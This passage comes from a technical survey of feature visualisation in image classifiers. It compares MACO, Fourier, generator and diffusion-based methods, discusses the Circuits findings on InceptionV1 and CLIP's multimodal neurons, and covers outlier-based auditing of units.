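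| Score | Network | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | FlexiViT | 1,473 | 1,815 | 1,866 |
| | ViT | 1,097 | 1,817 | 1,920 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 1,248 | 1,837 | 1,933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 230.68 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| | ViT | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| | ResNet50V2 | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |

A transferability score is the percentage of visualisations that another classifier assigns to the intended class. The entries list MACO first, then the Fourier method.

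| Classifier that judges the image | Made for FlexiViT | Made for ViT | Made for ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| Tiny ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |

MACO scores best in every comparison, though its lead in FID on ResNet50V2 is under 2 per cent. All three scores need a class to compare with, so they can assess visualisations of class outputs but not of channels or directions inside a network. They are also better for images that resemble photographs, and MACO takes its spectrum from photographs. If a network had learned something odd about a class, an image that showed this faithfully could score badly on all three. Fel and colleagues themselves warn that realistic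 images are not necessarily good explanations.

The comparison also changes more than the spectrum, because MACO has its own transformations. An ablation on FlexiViT removed MACO's parts one after another. (Its scores are on a different footing from those above, with a plausibility of 572 for full MACO instead of 1,473, so only comparisons within it are safe.)

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class score reached |
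|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

When neither method uses transformations, MACO has slightly better plausibility than the Fourier method and slightly worse FID. Removing the crops worsens MACO's FID by 91 points, far more than the 48 points that separate the complete methods. On this network, much of MACO's advantage therefore seems to come from the crops, or from the crops and the fixed spectrum together. Testing the Fourier method with the same crops and noise would distinguish between these explanations, but the ablation does not include that combination.

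MACO's lead was narrower in a later comparison by Görgün and colleagues, who tested it against the Fourier method on five networks. MACO did better on all five when CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified the pictures. It did better on four when each network classified its own visualisations, and on only two when measured by FID.

### Testing MACO on people

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment with 191 people recruited online, and excluded 17 who performed significantly below chance. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and participants chose the copy that they thought would activate a given class output more. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same object. One group saw four Fourier visualisations of the class beside the photographs,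 two groups saw MACO visualisations with or without the transparency map, and a control group saw no visualisations. Everyone completed 57 trials, covering 19 classes for each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT.

Compared with no visualisations, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without the transparency map and 2.0 with it. Compared with the Fourier pictures, it multiplied the odds by about 1.9 and 1.5 respectively. The Fourier pictures did not help significantly compared with no visualisations, and MACO's results with and without the map did not differ significantly.

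This is better evidence than the automatic scores because it measures what people can do with the pictures. But the units were classes such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "hot dog", so a participant who recognised the peacock could answer many trials from general knowledge, by choosing the copy that showed the bird more clearly. The experiment may therefore have measured how well a picture conveys its class name.

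The results also do not show that MACO's advantage grows with the size of the network. People found the ViT hardest to predict, but they did slightly better on ResNet50 than on the shallower VGG16. Letting each method's benefit vary by network did not improve the statistical model's fit.

### A unit tuned to one grating

The fixed magnitudes exclude some images that a unit may prefer. The following case is an argument from the formula, not an experimental result.

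Suppose a unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the weights form a vertical grating across the whole image, with one cycle every four pixels. If the total strength of the image is fixed, the image that activates the unit most is that grating alone. MACO cannot produce this image because it fixes the spectrum. In a 128-pixel image with power falling exactly as $1/f^2$, a grating of that period has about one part in 15,000 of the total power, excluding average brightness. Its contrast is therefore about 1/120 of what it would be with all the power.

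The only useful change MACO can make is to shift the phase of that one wave to match the unit. The other waves don't affect the activation, so their gradients are zero and they keep their starting phases. If those phases are random, the image is a field of soft blotches with stripes too faint to notice, and a person would learn nothing about the unit from it. The Fourier version could at least make the stripes stronger.

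This problem would affect units with small receptive fields less. MACO can line up waves of neighbouring frequencies so that they reinforce each other in one place and cancel elsewhere, producing a patch of stripes stronger than any single wave. Cropping also helps, because the fixed spectrum applies to the whole image while the network receives an enlarged part of it. The argument is therefore strongest for units that respond to a regular texture over a wide area. The published scores cover only class outputs, so they cannot be used to test it.

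Individual photographs also have spectra that differ from the average. A picture of railings has far more energy than average at the spatial frequency of the bars, so MACO could not reproduce it either. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation, including one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

### Searching the output of an image generator

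MACO constrains the image by a single statistic. Searching only among the images that a second network can generate is a much stronger constraint, and the idea is older than the Fourier method. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator $G$ that two of them, Dosovitskiy and Brox, had trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. The training favoured reconstructions that resembled the original in both pixels and features, and that a third network, trained to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs, classified as real.

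The optimiser adjusts neither pixels nor waves but the generator's input, a list of numbers $y$ called a code:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\big(a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

Each number in the code must also stay within a range based on the values that photographs produce. The resulting pictures show whole objects with realistic colours, such as a single table lamp in the centre of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues compared their pictures with those from earlier methods by eye, and chose the settings that gave the best-looking ones. They found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

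This realism could have come from the generator alone, so they tested that possibility directly. They trained three versions of CaffeNet, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies. In the first version, the altered photographs had their quarters shuffled; in the second, their colour channels were swapped; and in the third, they were blurred. The generator had learned only from normal photographs, so the altered classes would have looked normal if it had determined the pictures by itself. Instead, their visualisations showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail.

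They also asked why the pictures for some classes, such as "school bus", rarely showed the complete object. Only 2 per cent of the school bus photographs in the training set showed the bus in a standard view. When they put those photographs in a separate class and retrained the network, the picture for the new class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

These results are good evidence that the generator's images can show large differences in what networks have learned. They might still miss smaller ones, and the networks in the altered-class test all had the same design as the one whose activations the generator had learned to invert. Image quality was lower for GoogLeNet and lower still for a 50-layer ResNet, perhaps because the generator didn't match these networks or because gradients are weaker in deeper networks. The method also drew human and animal faces poorly, so a face-detecting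 unit might have seemed to detect something else.

### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, the distribution-matching method of Görgün and colleagues, compares the activations of the optimised image with those of real images and needs no generator. For a class output, the real images are randomly chosen photographs of the class. For a neuron or channel inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

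The program compares distributions of activations by sorting them. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 5, 0, 1 and 2 on the optimised image, and the sorted activations on the reference images average 0, 0, 1 and 6. Sorted from largest to smallest, the image's activations are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and their targets are 6, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean squared error is 0.75. An image that repeated the pattern everywhere, with activations of 5, 5, 5 and 5, would have an error of 16.75. Sorting ignores where the activations occur, so the objects can be anywhere, but the amount of each feature has to be realistic. Small penalties on total variation and overall strength remove leftover noise.

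For neurons inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron. A neuron that detects animals' ears, for example, often fires on photographs with grass in them, and matching without this weighting would reproduce the grass. VITAL estimates relevance by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a neuron's output among the earlier activations that contributed to it.

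The comparison covered the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises the class score and also uses feature statistics. The table gives the percentage of class visualisations that the studied network assigned to the right class, followed by the percentage for CLIP. The last column gives CLIP's result on photographs that the network classified correctly.

| Network | Fourier | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Photographs |
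|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3 / 6.7 | 29.4 / 12.9 | 100 / 29.9 | 99.9 / 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1 / 2.8 | 66.1 / 7.2 | – | 100.0 / 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 9.3 | 100 / 10.0 | 99.9 / 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 / 1.7 | 44.3 / 3.9 | – | 99.8 / 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 / 10.3 | 24.9 / 17.5 | – | 89.6 / 56.0 | 65.8 |

VITAL had a much lower FID than MACO on every network (lower is better), for example 58.8 against 360.7 on ResNet50. DeepInversion scored better still on the two networks where it ran. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is close to what VITAL optimises.

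Fifty-eight people also judged the pictures. They rated how well a picture matched its class name and how well a picture of an inner neuron matched the crops that excited it most, and they described a picture in their own words. In the rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods. In the description task, the median similarity to the true class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL, and the worst-performing pictures scored about 0.5 for VITAL and 0.25 for the others. The description task is the most convincing because participants had no label to prompt them. The crop-matching task favours a method that has copied the statistics of such crops.

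A larger doubt is whether VITAL's class pictures show what the class outputs respond to. In the main version of the method, the class determines only which photographs are used, and the loss compares activations in earlier layers. The loss does not use the weights that turn those activations into a class score. If someone swapped the last-layer weights of "candle" and "pineapple", VITAL would draw the same candle as before, although the "candle" output would now respond to pineapples. Its class pictures show which features of candle photographs the network represents, which is useful but different from showing what most strongly activates the output. CLIP's results fit this reading, since on ViT-L-16 it recognised VITAL's pictures more often than the photographs. That would be odd if CLIP's score measured faithfulness, but not if it measured how typical a picture is of its class.

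### Steering a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, can also serve as a prior. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) steers one such model, Stable Diffusion, with words. A language model, BERT, fills the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion draws the completed sentence, and the classifier processes the drawing. The optimiser changes only a short list of vectors placed in front of BERT's input. The gradient of the chosen unit's activation passes back through all three models to reach these vectors. This path is so long that the gradient alone was too small to be useful, so an additional loss encourages BERT to repeat the words that have worked best so far.

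Carnemolla and colleagues compared DEXTER mainly with DiffExplainer, an earlier method that optimises a prompt that need not consist of real words. On CLIP-IQA, an automatic measure of image quality, DEXTER scored 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89. A hundred online participants compared both methods' pictures with heatmaps showing where the classifier's features occur in photographs. They more often chose DEXTER's pictures as closer in meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's as closer in shape, texture and colour.

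The most informative test measured how many of 100 images generated for each class activated that class. It covered 30 classes, 15 associated with core features, which are part of the object, and 15 with spurious features, which only appear alongside it.

| Source of the prompt | Spurious | Core | Reported mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
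| DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

For core features, optimising the words added almost nothing over using the class name alone. Stable Diffusion can already generate a convincing member of the class from its name, so a good picture of a core feature is weak evidence that the method has learned anything about the classifier. The 20-point gain for spurious features is stronger evidence, because the optimised words must have added something missing from the name. But the results vary greatly between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 45 points.

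Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do without prompts, on the grounds that many features inside a network have no good description in words. Their method, EnergyDPS, draws samples instead of searching for a maximum. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under the diffusion model, the target is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta a(x)}.$$

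This distribution is the closest to $p$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence among all distributions with the same average activation. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates the unit's activation on it and shifts the noisy image slightly along the activation's gradient. The constant $\beta$ controls the size of this shift.

Suppose the diffusion model produces only three kinds of image, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and activations of 0, 2 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the new probabilities are about 0.30, 0.22 and 0.49. The rarest kind now accounts for nearly half the samples because it excites the unit most, but the other two still appear, so a viewer sees a range of images instead of one extreme.

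Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on the vision model DINOv3, using as units directions found by a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. They tuned each method to reach a similar activation, then scored the images for 100 random units with two automatic measures of image quality. They also asked four people and two AI models to describe what each set of four images had in common and rate its clarity from 1 to 4, without telling them which method had made the images.

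| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.51 | 15.34 | 16.20 |
| QualiCLIP (quality) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM (quality) | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Clarity, human raters | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

Raters' descriptions of the EnergyDPS pictures also agreed with one another slightly more. Matching the activations makes this comparison fairer than most, and unlike MACO's own evaluation, it covers units inside a network. But raters can find a picture clear and agree on a description that is wrong. Six raters can agree on "wings", for example, when the unit responds to something else that tends to appear on wings. Nobody checked the descriptions against new images.

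### How much of the picture comes from the prior

Fel and colleagues argue that a learned generator's contribution cannot be separated from that of the network under study, and Görgün and colleagues make the same objection. The formula for EnergyDPS shows how serious this problem can be. A unit might respond to dog fur and, more strongly, to a faint grid that no photograph contains. If the grid raises the activation by 10 but the diffusion model assigns such images a probability $e^{100}$ times lower than pictures of fur, then with $\beta = 1$ the grid would appear $e^{90}$ times less often. Every sample would show fur, and a researcher would conclude that the unit is a fur detector. A weaker prior would make the grid more likely to appear.

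Zhou and colleagues reply that weak priors also introduce bias. Maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ gives the peak of a distribution proportional to $e^{a(x)-\lambda R(x)}$, so the penalty $R$ acts as a prior too. A total-variation penalty, for example, assigns higher probability to smooth images. This prior describes photographs poorly, and it pulls the result away from the images the network handles in practice.

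They also object to looking for a peak at all, because the most probable point of a distribution can be unlike anything drawn from it. If the 49,152 values of a 128-pixel colour image each followed a standard normal distribution independently, the most probable image would be all zeros, but nearly every sample would have a length close to 222. An image that maximises a unit's activation may be just as unrepresentative of the images that normally excite it.

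The reply shows that a handmade penalty is not neutral, but it does less to answer the worry about attribution, and one of Zhou and colleagues' own experiments strengthens that worry. They added text guidance to EnergyDPS, using CLIP to steer the images towards a fixed text. The text score rose from 4 to 41 and the content of the images changed markedly, while the unit's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different images can therefore activate a unit about equally, and which of them a person sees depends on what else guides the search. Zhou and colleagues present this as a reason to avoid text guidance, but a diffusion model also guides the search, towards natural images. They concede that such a prior can miss evidence that affects the model being visualised but does not look natural.

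Which side is right for a given unit depends on whether the prior can draw what the unit responds to. Researchers can test this by training a network with a known peculiarity and checking whether the pictures reveal it, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their shuffled, recoloured and blurred classes. Carnemolla and colleagues ran a related test on classifiers that distinguished people in their twenties from people in their fifties, training one on data in which men were over-represented in the younger group and women in the older. A language model wrote reports from captions of DEXTER's images, and these closely resembled reports written from the training photographs, with an average similarity of 0.90 out of 1. But similarity was about as high for the classifier trained on balanced data, so the score is weak evidence that the method detects bias in particular. Stable Diffusion can also easily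 draw men and women of any age, so a harder test would use a peculiarity that is rare or absent in photographs, such as a faint grid, and run a weak and a strong prior on the same network.

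## What the images have shown about networks

Olah and colleagues used the Fourier parametrisation to make a picture for every channel of InceptionV1. The pictures change steadily from the early layers to the late ones. In a Google post that announced *Feature Visualization* in November 2017, they sorted the pictures into edges, textures, patterns, parts and objects. They described the network as using edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects.

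Part of this progression would appear whatever the network had learned, because receptive fields grow with depth and a neuron that covers only a few pixels can respond to an edge but not to a whole snout. The images add the finding that many channels with larger fields respond to things people can name. They can't show how the network gets from one stage to the next, because that depends on the weights between layers.

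*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits project, which used the weights of InceptionV1 to trace the connections between its units. One unit in the layer mixed4c responds to cars. Its weights show that wheels excite it at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows excite it at the top. The labels "wheel" and "window" came from feature visualisations, so a mistake in reading those images would carry over to the account of the circuit.

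Weights can also correct an impression that a picture gives. In at least one dog-head circuit, the network's response depends on where the parts are. The picture for one dog-head unit might suggest that it responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, because the picture's geometry is impossible for a real dog. Olah and colleagues traced the circuit through several layers and found separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which inhibit each other and are combined by later units. In the units for a head with a neck, a head excites the unit only on the correct side.

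High-low frequency detectors confused the researchers until they found a simple description: the units respond to fine patterns on one side of the receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. This helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. A later Circuits article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describes tests with synthetic images that vary one property at a time. It also reports that the units can fire where the frequency changes without an object boundary, so "boundary detector" would be the wrong label.

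### A unit for cats, foxes and cars

Some units do not fit a single label. The standard example is unit 55 of the layer mixed4e. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues visualised it with the diversity term and got images of cats, foxes and car bodies. *Zoom In* lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs for the same unit. The lists only partly overlap, which suggests how much judgement goes into describing such a unit.

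A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One such unit responds to both cats and cars. Photographs alone cannot rule out that it responds to some shared property that people overlook, such as two bright spots on a rounded shape. The images synthesised for the unit contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues conclude that it does not respond to anything these have in common. This is reasonable, but the diversity term makes the images differ, so it could make the things the unit responds to look more distinct than they are.

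The weights give a possible reason for the mixture. The car unit in mixed4c responds only to cars, but in the next layer the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

A later layer could still distinguish a car from a dog feature. Suppose a car raises the activation of each of 100 neurons by 0.1, and each neuron also has an activation of 1 for its own dog feature. A later unit that adds up all 100 activations, each with a weight of 0.1, outputs 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 for a car but only 0.1 for a single dog feature. The weighted sum therefore works as a car detector even though no single neuron does. If ten dog features appear at once, the sum is also 1, and the later unit can no longer distinguish them from a car.

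A picture of any one of these neurons would show its dog feature. To get a picture of a car, the optimiser would have to maximise the weighted sum, which is a direction in the layer's activation space. Polysemantic neurons also make circuits harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Researchers had considered directions before they had this explanation. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single neurons, but in 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons. The examples they displayed were hand-picked. They also added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron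 and got a black-and-white mosaic. They wrote that they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones existed.

### Curve detectors, the most thorough case

The Circuits researchers studied ten neurons in the layer mixed3b most closely. The pictures of each neuron show curves at a different orientation, and they still show curves when the diversity term is on. This suggested that the neurons detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments for that reading, starting with the pictures.

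Olah and colleagues regard the pictures as establishing a causal link between what they show and the neuron's firing, much as they argued in 2017. This is slightly too strong for a Fourier parametrisation, in which some of the content is a by-product. Still, a curve that appears every time is unlikely to be a by-product. The pictures do not show whether the neuron also fires for something else.

The dataset photographs that excite the neurons most contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that excite them moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves. For unit 379, however, many of the strongest examples are clocks, and someone who had only the photographs might have called it a clock detector. The synthesised image corrects that impression because it contains a curve and no clock.

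Without seeing the activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but strong activations are rare. The neuron fires in only about 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the photographs by how much they contribute to the neuron's average activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent.

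The researchers attributed the large remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To check this, they took photographs labelled as having no curve and synthesised images of the earlier units that had made the neuron fire. Many of the synthesised images showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The check is not fully independent, because the earlier layer has its own curve detectors. If one of them fired for something other than a curve, its synthesised image would probably still show a curve.

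Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the researcher knows exactly what is in the image. The Circuits team varied the orientation and radius of simple drawings and recorded the activations. The drawings that strongly excited a neuron, by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, were similar in orientation and curvature to the neuron's picture. Corners excited the neurons less than smooth arcs did, and the response rose as the corners became rounder. Changes to the drawings that a person could barely notice also moved the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the pictures had not revealed.

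In another test, the team rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. As that detector's activation fell, the detector for the next orientation became more active. The detectors therefore form a family that covers the full circle, although coverage is thin at a few orientations.

The remaining arguments come from the weights. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation are positive along an arc and zero or slightly negative elsewhere, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve where they would form a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron. Units in later layers use its output to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect.

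If this account is right, a person should be able to set the weights by hand, without training the network. The team did so, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the hand-built neurons with the originals on synthetic curves. Their activations are similar across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built neurons are less robust to colours and textures, so the account better explains how the originals detect shape than how they tolerate other variation.

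The pictures show short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call combing. They considered several causes, including wheel spokes, clock markings and a side effect of how the network builds its curve detectors, but combing still has no agreed explanation. A clear picture can thus contain a real and repeatable feature that nobody understands. The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They said they had understood the basics at first glance, but they could know that only because of the later work.

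### CLIP's neurons for themes

In March 2021 OpenAI applied the same tools to the image-and-text model CLIP. The researchers studied a version based on an enlarged ResNet-50 and combined feature visualisation with dataset examples. They reported that most of its neurons were readily interpretable, and that many responded to a theme rather than a particular appearance. The best-known of these neurons responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man.

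Such a neuron, like the cat-and-car unit, responds to things that look nothing alike, but here the things are related in meaning. The pictures alone cannot show whether a neuron responds to one theme or to several unrelated things, because the relation depends on what people know about spiders and comics. Researchers have to name the theme and then test whether new examples of it excite the neuron.

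The synthesised images also played a smaller part in the discovery of multimodal neurons than the published galleries suggest. According to the credits in Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Petrov and Goh first found the Spider-Man neuron in dataset examples. For several other neurons, Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images to estimate what the network had responded to at each level of activation. Goh also developed a variant of feature visualisation that steers the image towards chosen content, such as text, faces or architecture, to produce several images for one neuron.

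One neuron in OpenAI's CLIP responds both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs. If the neuron contributes to classification, writing dollar signs on a picture of something else should make CLIP more likely to label it a piggy bank. OpenAI's researchers used this method to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten text in ordinary photographs also often caused CLIP to misclassify them. OpenAI's strongest evidence that CLIP uses the association in its classifications came from these attacks rather than from the visualisations, although the text might also affect the result through other neurons.

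The same study showed the limits of examining neurons one at a time. CLIP could often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected the information lay in a direction or a more complicated structure. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also reports that feature visualisation was hard to get working on the largest CLIP models, for unclear reasons. Fel and colleagues later described similar trouble with other large networks.

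### Comparing units by each other's images

A layer may have thousands of units, too many for a person to examine closely. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) uses synthesised images to decide which units to examine. It generates the images with a Fourier parametrisation, then measures how every unit in a layer responds to every other unit's images, a step that does not require anyone to interpret the images.

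Let $\mu^i_j$ be the average activation of unit $j$ on the images synthesised for unit $i$. For two units, the method forms two vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu^i_i,\ \mu^i_j), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu^j_i,\ \mu^j_j), \qquad d(i,j) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})\big)}.$$

Suppose unit 1's images produce an activation of 10 in unit 1 and 1 in unit 2, while unit 2's images produce 2 and 8. The vectors (10, 1) and (2, 8) point in different directions, and the distance between them is 0.58. If the vectors were (10, 8) and (9, 10), each unit would respond strongly to the other's images, and the distance would be 0.08. A second version of the measure uses the activations of the whole layer instead of two units. An outlier detector then identifies units that are far from the others.

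Bykov and colleagues expected outliers to include units that had learned something irrelevant to the task. In the last feature layer of ResNet18, the detector flagged about 1 per cent of the 512 units, including neuron 154, whose synthesised images contained shapes like Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for text, but some of its photographs carry Chinese watermarks.

To test this reading, the researchers added random Chinese characters to ordinary photographs and compared the neuron's activations with and without them. The neuron separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.94, the highest in the layer. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 would be chance. The synthesised images of neuron 154 and its closest neighbours also made the network predict classes such as "carton", which earlier work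 had linked to Chinese watermarks. The neuron's sensitivity to the characters is therefore well established, and there is some evidence that the neuron affects the network's predictions.

The method found similar units in two other networks. In DenseNet121, neuron 427 responded to Latin text, with an AUC of 0.84. Bykov and colleagues then retrained the whole network on chest X-rays, and the AUC fell only to 0.81. Someone who reuses a trained network may therefore inherit a text detector that is irrelevant to the new task. The outlier detector had missed this neuron at its original threshold and flagged it only when Bykov and colleagues raised the share of outliers from 1 to 3.5 per cent.

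However, an outlier may not represent an unwanted feature. In CLIP, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, while the others seemed to respond to rare but legitimate things. Looking for outliers can also miss an unwanted feature that many units share, because it no longer stands out.

Bykov and colleagues also computed the distances with real photographs in place of synthesised images, and the photographs worked as well or better. They trained a network on both ordinary photographs and handwritten digits, then tested whether the distances identified the digit outputs as outliers. Averaged over five outlier detectors, the two-unit distance had an AUC of 0.90 with photographs and 0.89 with synthesised images. For the whole-layer version, which they used on ResNet18, the figures were 0.87 and 0.76. In a separate test on eight ImageNet networks, distances based on photographs agreed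 more closely with the distances between the classes' meanings than those based on synthesised images did.

Synthesis is most useful where suitable photographs are missing. CLIP's training images were never published, and the synthesised image for one of its units resembles *Star Wars*. The ImageNet photographs that activate this unit most strongly are misleading, because ImageNet has no *Star Wars* images. Stills from the films would be a simple way to test whether the unit responds to *Star Wars*, as the synthesised image suggests.

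### Directions chosen by people and by algorithms

Olah and colleagues raised the difficulty of choosing directions in 2017, and it has since become a field of its own. In one approach, a researcher chooses a concept, collects images with and without it, and fits a direction that separates their activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) inspected such concept vectors using Lucent, which optimises Fourier coefficients by default. A vector for "pool table" might classify photographs well because it responds to the room around the table. A picture of the vector can suggest this reliance on the room, which would not show up in the vector's accuracy on similar photographs.

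Sparse autoencoders learn a long list of directions without labels and express each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Applied to the early layers of InceptionV1, they split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. They also revealed additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family the Circuits team had described, even though that family was the most closely studied group of neurons.

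Researchers often illustrate sparse-autoencoder features with the photographs or image patches that activate them most, without synthesising any images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski synthesised images for such features, and Zhou and colleagues for similar ones, but both used diffusion models and did not adjust pixels or Fourier coefficients. Direct pixel optimisation now serves mainly as a baseline.

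### Images for a model of the brain

The Fourier parametrisation is still used, including on networks quite unlike InceptionV1. Bladon and Bent (2026) applied it to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity, in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. The model takes the internal activations of a video network, V-JEPA 2, and predicts the signal a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the cortex. Bladon and Bent wanted to know whether the model had learned what neuroscientists already know about particular regions.

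They optimised a grey still image for each of seven regions and presented it to the model as a video without motion. With $\hat{y}_v$ for the predicted activity at point $v$, $R$ for the points in the chosen region and $\bar{R}$ for all the others, the main part of the objective was

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R}\hat{y}_v \;-\; \frac{1}{|\bar{R}|}\sum_{v \in \bar{R}}\hat{y}_v.$$

Without the second term, the image tended to raise the predictions for many regions at once. A small penalty on the strength of the coefficients discouraged fine texture. Bladon and Bent ran 3,000 steps from each of five random starts.

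The images for four successive visual areas, V1 to V4, showed increasingly large patterns, as expected. Those for the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects, contained eyes, noses and jaw outlines. The images for MT, an area that responds to motion, contained streaks like those in a photograph of a fast-moving object. The images for a region that responds to places contained only straight lines, and Bladon and Bent declined to call them scenes.

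For the face area, TRIBE v2 predicted a response of 0.339 to the optimised image, about four times the 0.080 it predicted for a photograph of a face. It predicted 0.039 for a drawing of a face and −0.020 for random noise. Nobody showed the optimised image to a person in a scanner, so these predictions are not evidence that it would excite a real face area more than a photograph would. The comparison also used only one photograph, and another face might have given a different ratio.

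Two of the seven images were not selective for their target region. The image for V3 excited V4 more than V3 (0.251 against 0.179), and the image for V2 excited V1 slightly more than V2. The caption to the results table mentions only the V3 exception. These results may reflect the brain data, since neighbouring visual areas overlap in what they respond to.

The researchers disclose that they replaced one face in the main gallery with the clearest one their method had ever produced. They also found that the image with the highest activation was not always the most face-like, and they recommend choosing examples by eye. This can bias a test of whether a face will appear, because the person choosing already knows the expected answer. All five runs reportedly contained facial features, but no independent viewers judged them.

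Bladon and Bent avoided image generators so that any face would come from the encoder rather than from a generator trained on faces. Their parametrisation is nevertheless more restrictive than the 2017 version. It has coefficients only for a 64 × 64 grid, which they enlarge to 256 × 256 pixels, so the finest horizontal wave has a period of eight pixels. It omits the finer waves, which the standard version only makes harder to reach. This restriction favours broad shapes, though it does not produce faces by itself. When they restored colour on the same grid, the predicted response rose only from 0.339 to 0.343, and a tinted texture appeared over the face.

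The images are evidence about what TRIBE v2 has learned from brain recordings, including the perhaps surprising association between MT and frozen streaks. A claim about the cortex itself would need a comparison with held-out brain recordings, which Bladon and Bent leave to future work.

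## Whether the images help people predict a unit's behaviour

Most of the interpretations so far began with a researcher deciding what an image showed. A clear image can still suggest the wrong description, so several groups have tested such images on people. Participants see a unit's images and then predict how the unit will respond to new photographs.

### Choosing between two photographs

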